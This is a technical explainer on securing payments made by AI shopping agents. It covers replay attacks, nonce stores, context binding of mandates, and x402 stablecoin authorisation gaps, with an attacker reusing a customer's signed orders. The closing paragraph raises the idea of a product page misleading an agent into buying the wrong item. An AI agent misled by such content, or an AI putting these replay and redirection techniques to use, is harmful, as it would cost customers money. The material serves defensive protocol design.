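Software can prevent an unauthorised purchase only if the customer's permission includes a limit that the software can compare with the order. As evidence in a dispute, the permission can cover more than such limits, since the person settling the dispute can also read the product description, the return policy and the receipts.

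Suppose the agent buys the blue pair for $119, and Maya tells her bank that she never agreed to it. Under AP2, an investigator would verify both mandates and recompute the hash of the signed cart to confirm that the mandates cover the cart she is disputing. The investigator would then check that each receipt matches its closed mandate. If everything matched, the record would support the shop, because the blue shoes were on the list Maya approved. If the payment had been $139, the record would show that the credential provider had ignored her limit.

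Collecting all the documents may be harder than checking them. The bank's side of the payment has the Payment Mandate, but the agent and the shop have the Checkout Mandate. AP2 has no automated way to request the Checkout Mandate and doesn't specify how long each company must keep its copy. AP2 and the card networks have also left open who pays for a mistake.

EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework that might make such records easier to find. Its proposed Intent Services would let companies register what a customer authorised and retrieve it before, during and after a payment, according to PYMNTS. A card issuer could then check Maya's $120 limit before approving the charge, instead of requesting the record after she complains.

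## Replay: reusing a genuine signed message

In a replay attack, an attacker resends a genuine signed message without the signer's consent, so they don't need the operator's private key. If Mallory gets a copy of Maya's order for the $112 shoes and resends it to shop.example, the signature is still valid, and the shop could charge Maya twice. To prevent this, the shop must limit how long a signature works and keep a record of the signed requests it has accepted.

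### How signed requests leak

TLS keeps outsiders from copying a signature in transit, but every system that decrypts the request can copy it, including the shop's content delivery network and any proxy behind it. Meunier and Major tell proxies not to replay signatures against other proxies that serve the same shop, but a dishonest proxy can ignore the rule.

Copies of a signed request can also outlast the connection. A server may write full headers to its logs, and a developer investigating a failed checkout may save a trace of the whole request and attach it to a support ticket. Anyone who can read the log or the ticket can then reuse the signature until it expires.

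The agent itself can also send a second copy. If the shop's reply doesn't arrive in time, the agent's software may automatically resend the same bytes. The shop can't distinguish this retry from Mallory's copy by looking at the message.

### Why the signature check accepts a copy

The shop verifies both messages with the same three inputs, so it gets the same result:

```
Maya's order:    verify(public key, signature base, signature) → valid
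Mallory's copy:  verify(public key, signature base, signature) → valid
```

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that validating the signature ensures a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. Mallory's copy is authentic and unaltered, and a trustworthy source signed it, but that source didn't send this copy.

The same issue came up in an OpenID discussion of signing rules for financial services. One participant questioned the need for a nonce, because the signature already covered the creation time, an access token and a hash of the body. Another replied that the token and hash don't prevent replay of the whole message. A short time limit helps, and a nonce can reveal repeats within it.

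### Time limits

Maya's agent signed her order at 15:00:00 and set it to expire at 15:01:00. If Mallory finds the order in a log the next day and sends a copy, any shop that checks the times will reject it. But if Mallory sends the copy at 15:00:30, it will still pass that check.

A shop can reject a signature before the expiry time set by the agent's operator. Backman and colleagues describe that time as a hint from the signer. For example, a shop could refuse any signature more than a minute old, even if it was valid for 24 hours.

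Very short limits cause trouble when clocks disagree. If the shop's clock is 90 seconds fast, Maya's order appears to have expired before it arrives. If the clock is 90 seconds slow, the agent appears to have signed the order in the future. Cloudflare advises merchants to treat a sudden rise in expired signatures as a sign of clock problems.

Verifiers therefore usually allow some margin. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026), a design for messages between agents, accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds in the past or 60 seconds in the future. In its tests, receivers rejected every message dated 600 seconds too early or too late. Any margin also gives an attacker more time. If shop.example accepted signatures for 30 seconds after their expiry, Mallory could use Maya's order until 15:01:30.

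### Remembering nonces

The nonce in Maya's order, `Tz7b...Qe2`, lets the shop detect a second copy within the time limit, but only if the shop has stored the nonce from the first. The shop can process each signed request as follows:

```
1. If the creation time is too far in the future, reject.
2. If the signature has expired or is too old, reject.
3. Verify the signature and the body's digest. If either fails, reject.
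4. result = store.set_if_absent(
       key    = (agent.example, "Tz7b...Qe2"),
       expiry = when the shop would stop accepting this signature)
5. If result is "already present", reject as a replay.
6. Process the order.
```

The "set if absent" operation adds an entry only if the store doesn't already have it, and reports whether it did. It must be *atomic*, meaning no other operation can come between the check and the addition. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a system that checks signed user messages before an AI agent can act on them, uses this operation with a default time window of 300 seconds.

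If the shop instead looked up the nonce and then recorded it in a separate step, two copies could both succeed:

| Time | Server A receives Maya's order | Server B receives Mallory's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Looks up the nonce and finds nothing | |
| 1 ms | | Looks up the nonce and finds nothing |
| 2 ms | Records the nonce | |
| 3 ms | | Records the nonce |
| 4 ms | Places the order | Places the order again |

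With an atomic operation, the store handles one server's request completely before the other's, so only one server can place the order.

The shop should record the nonce only after verifying the signature. Otherwise Mallory could see the nonce and send it in a request with an invalid signature before Maya's order arrived. The shop would record the nonce, reject Mallory's request and then reject Maya's genuine order as a replay.

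Lohe and Allen nevertheless place the nonce check before the signature check in their list of Cloudflare's steps. This order is safe if the early check looks up the nonce without recording it, and it avoids verifying the signature on an obvious repeat. The overview page for TAPKit, Cloudflare's experimental toolkit for merchants, describes checking the nonce early and writing it late. The late write must be a "set if absent" operation, or two copies that arrive together could both pass the early check and be accepted.

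The entry in the example includes the operator's address, so another operator can't block Maya's order by using the same nonce first. The receiver must also keep the entry for as long as the message is acceptable. Under the limits in *Agent Transfer Protocol*, a message dated 60 seconds in the future stays acceptable for 360 seconds. If the receiver deleted the entry after 300 seconds, an attacker would have a minute to replay the message.

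The server should process the order only after checking the request. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, likewise has servers make changes only after checking the time window, the stored nonces and the signer's permissions.

### What the store costs

The number of nonces in the store is the number of requests per second multiplied by the time the shop keeps each one. For a large verifier that handles 10,000 signed requests a second and uses 100 bytes for each nonce:

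| Time kept | Nonces in the store | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 600,000 | 60 MB |
| 300 seconds | 3 million | 300 MB |
| 8 minutes | 4.8 million | 480 MB |
| 24 hours | 864 million | 86.4 GB |

A single server can easily hold five minutes of nonces in memory, but a full day of them needs 288 times as much space. Short signature lifetimes therefore make replay protection stronger and greatly reduce the memory it needs.

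The store can still fill up or fail. When it does, *Agent Transfer Protocol* has the receiver return a temporary error instead of accepting a message it can't check. Meunier and Major are less strict, but warn that when the store is unavailable, a valid signature is not evidence that the verifier has detected or prevented replay. A shop could reasonably keep showing product pages during such a failure but refuse checkouts until the store recovers.

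### Several data centres

A large shop or content delivery network may receive requests at many data centres. Suppose Maya's order goes to one in Virginia and Mallory sends the copy to one in Frankfurt. If each data centre keeps its own record of used nonces, the nonce is new to both, so both accept the order. Ten data centres with separate records could each accept the same signed order once.

The problem can arise even within one building. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with healthcare agents, keeps used nonces in the memory of each receiving program. This works while one copy of the program handles all the requests, but a second copy would not have the first copy's list. A restart would also erase the list, though the program could then refuse anything signed before the restart. Kodathala instead requires all the programs that check messages to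 share one store of used nonces.

A nonce store shared across continents slows each check, because a server in Frankfurt may have to wait for a reply from Virginia. Alternatively, the network can use a hash of the nonce to choose which data centre stores it. Every copy of Maya's order is then checked against the same store, though some requests still have to wait for a distant reply.

A shop doesn't need the same replay protection for every request. Replaying a request for an ordinary product page gains Mallory little more than the page, so a local nonce store, or none, may be enough. Checkouts are much rarer and more valuable, so they justify the delay of a shared nonce store.

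### A nonce chosen by the shop

The shop can also choose the nonce itself. When Maya's agent tries to check out, shop.example can refuse the request and reply with the same Accept-Signature header it uses to ask for wider coverage, adding `nonce="Gf6w...1Xs"`. The agent then signs the order again with that nonce. Mallory can't do this with a copy of the old order, because changing the nonce breaks the signature and making a new signature requires the private key. The shop accepts only nonces it has issued and deletes each one when an agent uses it, and that deletion must also be atomic.

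The method requires an extra round trip. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel each way, checkout takes at least 100 milliseconds longer. Maya wouldn't notice a single delay of this length, but an agent that had to sign every page request twice would send twice as many requests. The method also fails if the agent doesn't support Accept-Signature.

In their August 2026 draft, Meunier and Major suggested two other nonce policies for shops worried about dishonest proxies. The agent could derive the nonce from public information such as the current date, which spares the shop the round trip, but a nonce based on the date alone would not let the shop detect a copy sent later that day. Or each nonce could be the hash of the previous one, so the shop would need to remember only the latest. But agents often request several pages at once, and the chain would break if those requests arrived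 out of order. The September version omits both policies.

### What Web Bot Auth and the Trusted Agent Protocol require

The August draft of Web Bot Auth said agents should include a nonce, preferably 64 random bytes, and must not repeat it while the signature was valid. Shops could check the nonce against a global store, a local one or not at all. The September working-group draft leaves the nonce optional, as in RFC 9421, and says that a signed message "can still be replayed".

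A nonce only ever protected shops that stored it, so the change takes no protection away from other shops. But agents now have less reason to include a nonce, so shops that rely on nonces must ask for them.

TAP is stricter. Lohe and Allen write that agents must include a nonce under both Visa's and Mastercard's schemes. According to Cloudflare, merchants using TAP track each nonce for the signature's eight-minute window, and TAPKit's tests include one for signatures with a longer lifetime. The rules compare as follows:

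| | Signature lifetime | Does the agent include a nonce? | Does the shop check for repeats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth, August 2026 | At most 24 hours (recommended) | Recommended | Optional |
| Web Bot Auth, September 2026 | At most 24 hours (recommended) | Optional | Optional |
| TAP, as described for TAPKit | At most 8 minutes | Required | Yes, for 8 minutes |

Other profiles of RFC 9421 also add these protections. *PCM* (2026), a paper on verifiable messages between agents, notes that the agent protocol ANP combines RFC 9421 signatures with a time window and a store of used nonces.

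Lohe and Allen wrote that Web Bot Auth could be the foundation for making every commerce request "verifiable, time-based, and non-replayable". Web Bot Auth alone doesn't prevent replay, as its draft now states. TAP's rules can, but only if the verifier checks and stores each nonce in one atomic operation, keeps it for as long as it accepts the signature, and applies the check across every data centre where a copy might arrive. If a merchant verifies TAP signatures without storing nonces, Mallory has up to eight minutes to reuse an order.

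The signature on Lohe and Allen's own sample request is valid for an hour, so a verifier that enforced the eight-minute limit would reject it. A verifier that accepted the signature but deleted the nonce after eight minutes would let Mallory replay the request during the remaining 52 minutes.

TAPKit's test suite checks that a verifier rejects a replay. If a test sends the second copy after the first has finished, it won't reveal the race between two servers, so a merchant should also send two copies at the same moment, preferably to different data centres.

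### Precomputed signatures as bearer credentials

If an operator signs once and attaches the same signature to many requests, that signature can become a bearer credential, with the same weakness as an API key. Suppose agent.example creates a signature each morning that covers only the site and the address of its keys, and lasts 24 hours. Anyone who copied it could send shop.example any request they liked until the next morning, including an order with a new body.

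Meunier and Major forbid shops and operators from treating a precomputed signature as a long-lived access credential, and warn against asking users to copy long-lived signatures into third-party tools. Developers shouldn't blindly copy the test signatures in their draft. Several of them expire in December 2124, almost 100 years after their creation date, so that the tests will keep working.

Reusing a signature saves some data because newer versions of HTTP let an agent send a repeated header once and then refer back to it, whereas the agent must send each new signature in full. Meunier and Major don't consider this saving a good reason to sign less of each request.

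A shop can also avoid repeated checks by verifying one signature and then giving the agent a session token, much like the cookie a website sets after a login. But a thief can steal and replay the token too. Meunier and Major warn that a session extends the original signature's reach unless the token expires no later than the signature and permits nothing more. If Maya's agent makes a signature valid for one minute, a session within that limit also lasts at most a minute, which saves little work. A signature valid for longer would make sessions more useful but give thieves more time.

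### Replaying a mandate

A shop that rejects every repeated request can still accept the same permission twice. Maya's mandate allows her agent to buy one pair of shoes for up to $120 before midnight. The agent could buy a pair at 11:00 and another at 14:00, signing each request with a new nonce. The shop would find no repeated nonce, and each purchase would meet Maya's conditions when checked on its own.

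*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* therefore uses separate nonces for requests and authorisations. In its healthcare example, the insurance agent marks an authorisation as used only after validating it and the related inputs, so a request containing a mistake doesn't use up a genuine authorisation.

AP2's mandates need similar protection. Lan and colleagues propose giving each mandate a nonce and using an atomic operation to ensure that a verifier accepts the nonce only once. Louck and colleagues explain that this prevents someone from reusing an old mandate in a new transaction.

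The verifier has to keep its record of a mandate for longer than its record of a request. Maya's mandate runs from 09:00 to midnight, so the verifier must keep the mandate's nonce until midnight, even though each request signature lasts only a minute. All the companies that could accept the mandate for payment must also share this record, or the agent could use the mandate once with each company.

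### Retrying an order without paying twice

Suppose shop.example accepts Maya's order for the shoes and charges her $112, but the connection fails before the confirmation reaches the agent. If the agent sends the same message again, the shop rejects the repeated nonce, which prevents a second charge but leaves the agent unable to determine whether the order went through. If the agent signs the order again with a new nonce, the new message passes every replay check and the shop may charge Maya twice.

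Some designs limit when a sender may retry. In *Agent Transfer Protocol*, the sender retries after network failures but stops shortly before the message reaches the 300-second age limit, normally with ten seconds left. This avoids pointless retries, but a shop also needs a way to recognise when two requests are attempts at the same purchase.

An *idempotency key* serves this purpose. It is a unique value that identifies the order, while the nonce identifies one signed message. The agent creates the key when it decides to buy and keeps it for every attempt:

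| | First attempt | Retry |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | `Tz7b...Qe2` | `Hc5m...8Lp` |
| Signature | Made at 15:00:00 | Made at 15:00:20 |
| Idempotency key | `order-7f31` | `order-7f31` |
| What the shop does | Charges $112 and saves the confirmation | Returns the saved confirmation |
| What reaches the agent | Nothing | The confirmation |

After checking the signature and nonce, the shop handles the key like this:

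```
1. result = orders.set_if_absent(
       key   = (agent.example, "order-7f31"),
       value = (hash of the order, "in progress"))
2. If the key is new, charge the customer, save the
   confirmation and return it.
3. If the key exists with a different order hash, reject.
4. If the key exists and the order is still in progress,
   ask the agent to try again later.
5. If the key exists and the order is complete, return
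   the saved confirmation without charging again.
```

The order hash stops the agent from accidentally using one key for two different purchases. The first step must be atomic because, as with nonces, two attempts could arrive together. The shop should also send the same key to its payment processor, if the processor supports this. Otherwise the shop's server could crash after charging Maya but before saving the confirmation, and a later attempt to complete the order might charge her again.

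The agent's signature must cover the idempotency key, whether the key is in a header or the body. If it didn't, and the shop failed to check nonces, Mallory could change the key and turn a copy of Maya's order into a new purchase.

Even a signed idempotency key doesn't replace the nonce. If Mallory sent an exact copy of Maya's order to a shop that checked only the idempotency key, the shop wouldn't charge Maya again, but it would send Mallory the saved confirmation, perhaps with Maya's name and address. The shop also has to keep idempotency keys for as long as an agent might reasonably retry, which could extend hours past the original signature's expiry.

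## Context binding: tying a signature to one merchant, order and payment

A shop that blocks every replay can still accept a genuine signature for something its signer never approved. This can happen when a signature covers too little of a request, or when a mandate or payment does not specify its shop and order. *Context binding* puts those details into the signed text, so the signature fails if it is used for a different shop or order.

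### What each covered component prevents

Web Bot Auth's minimum signature covers only the site's name and the address of the operator's keys. Suppose Maya's agent signs its request for the shoe page this way, and Mallory finds a copy in a log. Mallory can attach the signature to a very different request:

```
The agent's request:   GET /shoes?size=10

Mallory's request:     POST /checkout
                       {"item":"gift card","total":"500.00"}
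```

Both requests go to shop.example, so the signature is valid on both until it expires, and the shop attributes the gift card order to agent.example. Mallory still has to pay for the gift card, but the signature could help get a stolen payment card past a filter that blocks unknown bots. A nonce store won't catch the reuse if the shop records nonces only at checkout, because it will have no record of the one from the product page.

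Meunier and Major advise agents that want a narrower signature to cover more of the request. Each component stops a different change:

| What Mallory changes | What the signature must cover to fail |
|---|---|
| The site, from shop.example to another shop | @authority or @target-uri |
| The method, from GET to POST | @method |
| The page, from /shoes to /checkout | @path or @target-uri |
| The size in the web address, from 10 to 8 | @query, @target-uri or the @query-param for size |
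| An extra item in the web address, such as &gift=yes | @query or @target-uri |
| The delivery address in the body | Content-Digest, if the shop also hashes the body |
| A cookie or another header | That header |

The signature on Maya's checkout covered seven components and would have stopped every change in the table except the last.

That gap would matter if shop.example kept carts on its own server and used a cookie to find them. The signed order might then contain only an instruction to buy, which is the same for every cart. Mallory could swap the cookie for one that leads to another cart, and the agent's signature would appear to approve its contents. Backman and colleagues advise verifiers to trust only the signed parts of a message, and suggest removing sensitive unsigned parts before processing the rest. Here, the shop would need the signature to cover the cookie or the cart's contents.

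The site's name doesn't always identify the merchant, either. Suppose checkout.example handles orders for thousands of small shops and identifies each shop by a number in the body. A signature over @authority is valid for all of them. Unless the signature also covers the body, an attacker could change the number and send Maya's order to a different shop.

Faulty software can undo the protection even when the agent signs enough of the request. Header names may not begin with @, but some servers accept them anyway. If an attacker adds a header called `@method` with the value GET to a POST request, a faulty verifier might read that header instead of the real method and accept a signature made for a GET request. Verifiers must therefore derive every component whose name begins with @ from the request itself, not from a header with that name. Similarly, if one server builds the signature base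 and passes it to another, the second may approve a request that doesn't match the signature base.

### Lifting a signature onto another message

Suppose agent.example uses a remote browser from browser.example. Both companies sign the request for the shoe page, and the browser company's signature also covers the agent's signature headers. A careless choice of components might look like this:

```
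agent:     "@method" "@authority" "@path"
           "signature-agent";key="agent"

browser:   "@authority"
           "signature-agent";key="browser"
           "signature-input";key="agent"
           "signature";key="agent"
```

The agent's entry in the Signature-Input header lists the names of the covered components but not their values. Mallory can therefore copy all the signature headers from the request for /shoes onto a request for /gift-cards. The agent's signature fails because it covers the path, but the browser company's signature still passes because the site and the copied headers are unchanged. A shop that checked only this outer signature would appear to have proof that agent.example had signed a request for gift cards.

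Meunier and Major prevent this by requiring the outer signature to cover every component that the inner one covers. The browser company would have to add the method, the path and the agent's Signature-Agent entry to its signature, and Mallory's new path would then invalidate both signatures. If the browser company has altered something the agent signed, it must leave the agent's signature out of its own. The shop must also check each signature separately, since a valid outer signature doesn't make the inner one valid.

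Signed replies have a related weakness. Suppose shop.example signs its order confirmations, and each confirmation covers the signature value from the order but nothing else in it. Backman and colleagues describe an attack that would work as follows:

1. The agent signs Maya's order, and Mallory intercepts it.
2. Mallory writes a different order and constructs a new key pair for which the agent's signature value is also a valid signature on that order. This is possible with some signature algorithms.
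3. The shop verifies Mallory's order with Mallory's public key, accepts it and signs a confirmation that covers the signature value.
4. Mallory forwards the confirmation to Maya's agent. The agent finds its own signature value in it, verifies the shop's signature and concludes that the shop has accepted Maya's order.

The shop never received Maya's order. Her agent can prevent the attack by also signing the parts of the request that distinguish it from others, such as the path and a digest of the body.

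An attacker who can alter requests in transit can add a signature to an order without changing the existing one. If the shop rejected every order that had an invalid signature, Mallory could block Maya's purchase by adding one.

### Redirecting a mandate

A mandate passes through more systems than a single request does, so there are more places for it to leak. In their February 2026 paper, Lan and colleagues, a team at eBay, describe four threats to AP2 mandates:

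| Threat | How it might affect Maya |
|---|---|
| Same-context replay | Her agent's retry software submits one mandate twice to shop.example |
| Cross-context replay | Someone uses a mandate meant for shop.example at another shop |
| Misuse after a context leak | A log exposes her budget and the mandate, and someone uses the mandate for something else |
| Observability-based replay | Someone with access to monitoring tools copies the mandate from a trace and submits it |

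The last two describe how an attacker obtains a mandate, and the resulting attack is then one of the first two.

To stop a mandate from working in the wrong place, the team's verifier uses a *context hash*:

```
context hash = SHA-256(task.id || agent.id || merchant.id || scope)
```

The symbol || means the values are joined together, and the scope is the type of action the mandate allows. The signed mandate contains this hash. When a request arrives, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent it has authenticated, the merchant the request is addressed to and the operation requested. If Mallory sends Maya's mandate to another shop, the merchant identifier differs, so the hashes don't match.

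Developers need to join the values carefully, because without separators, task 12 and agent 3 would give the same text as task 1 and agent 23.

Lan and colleagues write that their verifier needs no change to AP2's mandate format, but it can only compare hashes if whoever creates each mandate has included one. A single hash also can't cover several options. If Maya approved five shops and let her agent choose, nobody could compute the final hash until the agent had chosen.

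The verifier checks each request in this order:

1. Verify the mandate's signature.
2. Check that the mandate is recent enough.
3. Recompute the context hash and compare it with the signed one.
4. Record the mandate's nonce in one atomic operation, and reject the request if the nonce is already there.
5. Forward the request to the merchant or payment company.

The verifier records the nonce only after checking the context, so Mallory can't use it up by sending Maya's mandate to the wrong shop.

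The team tested the two added checks separately and together:

| Verifier | Same-context replay | Cross-context replay and redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With the context hash | Accepted | Blocked |
| With single use | Blocked | Accepted |
| With both | Blocked | Blocked |

A context hash can't stop someone from reusing a mandate for a second purchase at the intended shop, because the context is the same both times. A single-use nonce prevents that reuse, but it can't stop a thief from redirecting a mandate that hasn't been used yet, because the nonce is still new.

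In a simulation with a mock merchant, the complete verifier blocked all the attacks and the baseline, which lacked both checks by design, blocked none. These results show what each check does, but not how often attacks succeed against deployed payment systems, which may have other defences.

In the speed tests, the verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second. In a separate breakdown totalling 3.7 milliseconds, verifying the signature took 2.5 milliseconds, recording the nonce took 1.0 and comparing the context hash took 0.2. A verifier that already checks signatures could therefore add context binding with almost no delay.

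### What AP2 now requires

Lan and colleagues studied AP2 as Google had announced it in September 2025, and their baseline checked only signatures and expiry dates. Version 0.2 of AP2 requires more than that. Suppose Maya's agent has closed mandates for a $112 cart at shop.example:

| Attempted misuse | What version 0.2 requires |
|---|---|
| Use the Checkout Mandate for another cart | The shop compares the mandate's hash with the cart it sent for approval |
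| Use it at another shop | That shop makes the same comparison, and its own cart has a different hash |
| Use the payment credential for another order | The payment processor checks that the credential is limited to this checkout |
| Change a term that Maya fixed in an open mandate | The verifier checks that the closed mandate repeats it unchanged |
| Use an open mandate for a second cart | The agent must not present it again unless the previous attempt was rejected |

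The first four rules, from AP2's main specification and its *Agent Authorization*, bind a mandate to its context much as the eBay team's hash does. Software that follows them would therefore block the redirections that the eBay team's baseline accepted.

The rule against using an open mandate twice is weaker because it relies on the agent to behave well, even though AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. The specification's verification steps do not include a check by shops or payment companies for whether they have seen an open mandate before. A shop that wants this protection has to keep its own record of the open mandates it has seen.

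AP2's sample closed mandate also has an `aud` field, which normally names the intended recipient. Its value is "merchant", which could describe any shop. A developer who copied the sample would rely on the cart hash alone to tie the mandate to shop.example. Using the shop's own identifier instead would let every other shop reject the mandate immediately.

The cart can change after the shop has signed it. Suppose shop.example signs a $112 cart during a sale, Maya approves it, and the price returns to $139 before the agent submits the order. The shop's signature on the old cart is still valid. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a protocol for checkouts between AI platforms and shops, has a rule for this. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the mandate contains the whole signed cart, and the shop must do two things with it:

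- verify its own signature on that cart
- confirm that the cart's identifier, totals and items match the current checkout session.

The $112 cart would fail the second check because the current total is $139. Each session has its own identifier, so a mandate for one session also fails in any other, even if the goods are identical, and the shop can return the error `mandate_scope_mismatch`. Once both sides have agreed to use AP2, neither may switch to an ordinary checkout, so an attacker can't avoid these checks by removing the mandate.

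### Cards and stablecoins

A mandate can contain every relevant limit and still not control the payment, because the software that moves the money may never receive it. For card payments, the company that issues the card token can enforce limits itself. If the agent pays with a token limited to shop.example and $112, the issuer checks the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves, and can decline the charge if another shop submits the token. The issuer keeps these limits in its own records, so Maya's signature doesn't have to cover them.

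*Stablecoins* are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. A *token contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain, keeps the balances and moves the money. *Signed but Unbound* (Shengwei You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this contract checks only the fields that the customer's wallet signed. Any other limit in the mandate holds only if whoever has the signature, such as the agent, the merchant or a company in between, respects it.

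Many agents that pay with stablecoins use *x402*, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. AP2 has an extension for it. If shop.example accepted x402, Maya's purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent tries to check out. The shop replies with HTTP code 402, "Payment Required", and specifies the amount, the currency, the account to pay and a time limit.
2. Maya's wallet signs an authorisation for that payment, and the agent sends it to the shop.
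3. A *facilitator*, a company that deals with the blockchain for the shop, checks the authorisation and submits it to the token contract.
4. The contract verifies the signature and moves the money.

The usual authorisation has six fields. For Maya's shoes they might be:

```
from:         Maya's account
to:           shop.example's account
value:        112 USDC
validAfter:   15:00:00
validBefore:  15:05:00
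nonce:        8c41...e7b0
```

USDC is a stablecoin worth about a dollar. The signature also ties the payment to one blockchain and one token, but the signed fields don't include the order or the facilitator.

### The authority gap

You and colleagues call the difference between the mandate and the payment signature the *authority gap*. They define it with two sets of possible events on the blockchain:

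```
authority gap = events that someone holding the signature can cause
                minus events that the mandate permits
```

Maya's mandate permits at most one transfer, of exactly $112, made by the chosen facilitator to shop.example within the five minutes, and it must count as payment for this order alone. If a holder of the signature can cause nothing else, the authorisation is *mandate-exact*.

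The paper compares payment methods using nine classes of violation. The last column gives the result for the usual x402 payment:

| Class | Example for Maya's order | Usual x402 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The money goes to Mallory | Prevented |
| Overdraw | One transfer takes $113 | Prevented |
| Total | Several transfers take more than $112 between them | Prevented |
| Late | The transfer happens after the deadline | Prevented |
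| Redeemer | Someone other than the chosen facilitator submits the payment | **Possible** |
| Order | The payment counts towards a different $112 order | **Possible** |
| Chain | The signature also works on another blockchain | Prevented |
| Residual | Someone can take more money after the purchase | Prevented |
| Revoke | The payment goes through after Maya cancels it | Prevented, if the cancellation arrives first |

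The nine classes don't cover everything. An older payment method lets the customer give someone an allowance to transfer money up to a set limit. With an allowance of $112, that person could make two transfers of $56 without exceeding the limit, even though Maya agreed to one payment of $112.

In one study, You and colleagues predicted which violations each of 12 configurations would prevent, then tested the predictions on local copies of contract code, most of it taken from the live network. Some configurations were payment methods already in use, and others changed one feature to isolate its effect. The researchers ran 106 of the 108 combinations of configuration and violation, with 300 randomly generated mandates each, and all 31,800 trials matched the predictions.

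That total makes the evidence look larger than it is. Within each combination, all 300 mandates gave the same result, so the researchers suggest treating the trials as 106 checks that the code behaves as specified. They also wrote the predictions, the attacks and the scoring themselves.

The allowance method did much worse than x402. Even when the allowance was for the exact amount, its holder could send the money to itself, draw it after the deadline or apply it to another order.

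### Why a random nonce leaves the order open

The token contract requires the nonce to be new, but doesn't restrict how the wallet chooses it. Wallets that use x402 normally pick it at random, so it has no connection to the order.

Suppose Mallory also orders a $112 pair of shoes from shop.example and obtains Maya's signed authorisation before anyone has used it. Mallory uses it to pay for the second order. The contract moves $112 from Maya's account to the shop, as she authorised. If the shop checks only that the right amount has reached its account, it may send the shoes to Mallory and treat Maya's order as unpaid.

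The shop could record which nonce arrived with which order, so that it doesn't count one payment twice. But if Mallory presents the authorisation first, the shop would record it against Mallory's order.

You and colleagues' solution is for the wallet to compute the nonce from the terms of the purchase:

```
Random:     nonce = 32 random bytes
Computed:   nonce = hash(blockchain, token, Maya's account,
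                    shop's account, 112 USDC, time limits,
                    facilitator, order-7f31, hash of the cart)
```

The shop knows these terms from its own quote, so it can compute the nonce that should accompany each order. When Mallory presents Maya's authorisation, its nonce doesn't match the one the shop computes for Mallory's order, so the shop rejects the payment. Mallory can't change the nonce because Maya's signature covers it.

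In the trials, this change alone reduced successful order substitutions from 300 out of 300 to none. The token contract doesn't need to change, because it treats a computed nonce like any other unused value. If Maya buys a second identical pair, the shop must give the new order its own identifier. Otherwise the wallet could compute the same nonce, and the contract would reject the payment.

Payments with identical terms are common. A study by You et al. examined 20-second slices of activity on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network. It found that 40.1% of payments had the same payer, payee and amount as another payment in the same slice, with overlapping validity periods. A merchant that checked only the payee and amount could not tell such payments apart.

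### Payments that anyone can submit

A computed nonce doesn't control who submits the payment. The usual type of authorisation is a limited bearer credential, because the token contract accepts it from anyone who has a copy. The holder can't redirect the money, since the signature fixes the payee and amount, but can still interfere in two ways:

- **Submitting it first.** The facilitator's own attempt then fails, so the shop may think that Maya hasn't paid.
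- **Holding it back.** Someone who intercepts the authorisation can wait and submit it at any time before the deadline, perhaps after Maya has given up and bought the shoes elsewhere.

You et al. sampled 26,653 USDC authorisations on Base, from 60 short periods between May and November 2026. In 98.7% of cases, anyone holding the authorisation's signature could have redeemed it. The study measured exposure and did not look for actual interference. The median payment was about half a cent, so the sample was far from typical of shoe purchases.

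Short deadlines limited the exposure. Half of the authorisations the researchers could decode had less than five minutes left when someone redeemed them, but 0.6% had more than 30 days left.

USDC also offers a type of authorisation that only the payee can submit. It would prevent this interference, but it doesn't fit x402 well, because the facilitator submits the payment and the merchant receives it. An ordinary merchant account can't run code during the facilitator's transaction, so the payment has to go through a separate contract that receives the money and passes it on.

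### Mandatelock

You and colleagues built a contract of this kind, called Mandatelock. Maya's wallet would sign an authorisation that names the Mandatelock contract as the payee and includes a nonce computed from the terms. The contract then does the following in a single transaction:

1. It checks the token, the time and that the caller is the chosen facilitator.
2. It computes the nonce from the terms the facilitator supplied.
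3. It asks the token contract for the payment, using that nonce and Maya's signature. If the facilitator changed the order or the shop, the nonce is different and the signature fails.
4. It confirms that exactly $112 arrived and forwards it to shop.example.
5. It logs the nonce and the order identifier, which the shop compares with its own quote.

The contract rejected all 10,800 attempts that used an altered mandate. A proof also shows that it enforces the signed mandate exactly if the token contract and the cryptography work as expected and the customer's signing software is trustworthy.

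The main options compare as follows. *Gas* measures the computing work for which a blockchain charges a fee:

| Payment method | Can anyone submit it? | Could it pay for another order? | Does the signing request name the merchant? | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual x402 payment, random nonce | Yes | Yes | Yes | 78,553 |
| Usual x402 payment, computed nonce | Yes | No | Yes | 78,553 |
| Only the payee can submit, random nonce | No | Yes | Yes | 78,588 |
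| Only the payee can submit, computed nonce | No | No | Yes | 78,580 |
| Mandatelock | No | No | No | 98,084 |
| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol | No | No | No | 151,358 |

Mandatelock uses 25% more gas than a plain payment that only the payee can submit. At November 2026 prices the difference was $0.00018, which is negligible when buying a pair of shoes. But the fee on the median payment in the sample would rise from 13% of the amount to 16%.

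Its more serious drawback is that the customer may not see which merchant or order they are approving. When the researchers tested Mandatelock with MetaMask, a popular wallet, the approval screen gave the contract's address as the recipient and showed neither the merchant nor the order label. Changing the order changed only the nonce, which looks like a random string. An attacker who controlled the software that prepares the payment could compute the nonce for Mallory's shop instead, and Maya would see the same recipient and the same $112. A wallet could solve this by receiving the mandate along with the payment request, recomputing the nonce and displaying the merchant and order it stands for.

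Mandatelock also handles only immediate payments. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol can hold money until an order ships and refund it afterwards, and it already combines a computed nonce with a check on who submits the payment. It uses about 50% more gas than Mandatelock, but a shop that lets Maya return shoes that don't fit may find these features worth the extra fee. The protocol accounted for only 0.5% of the sample.

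## Valid signatures on purchases the customer did not want

A signature protects an order only after the agent signs it. If a product page misleads Maya's agent before then, the agent can put the wrong shoes in the cart and sign the order. The request signature will be valid, the mandates will match the cart, and the payment will reach the shop named in the cart.

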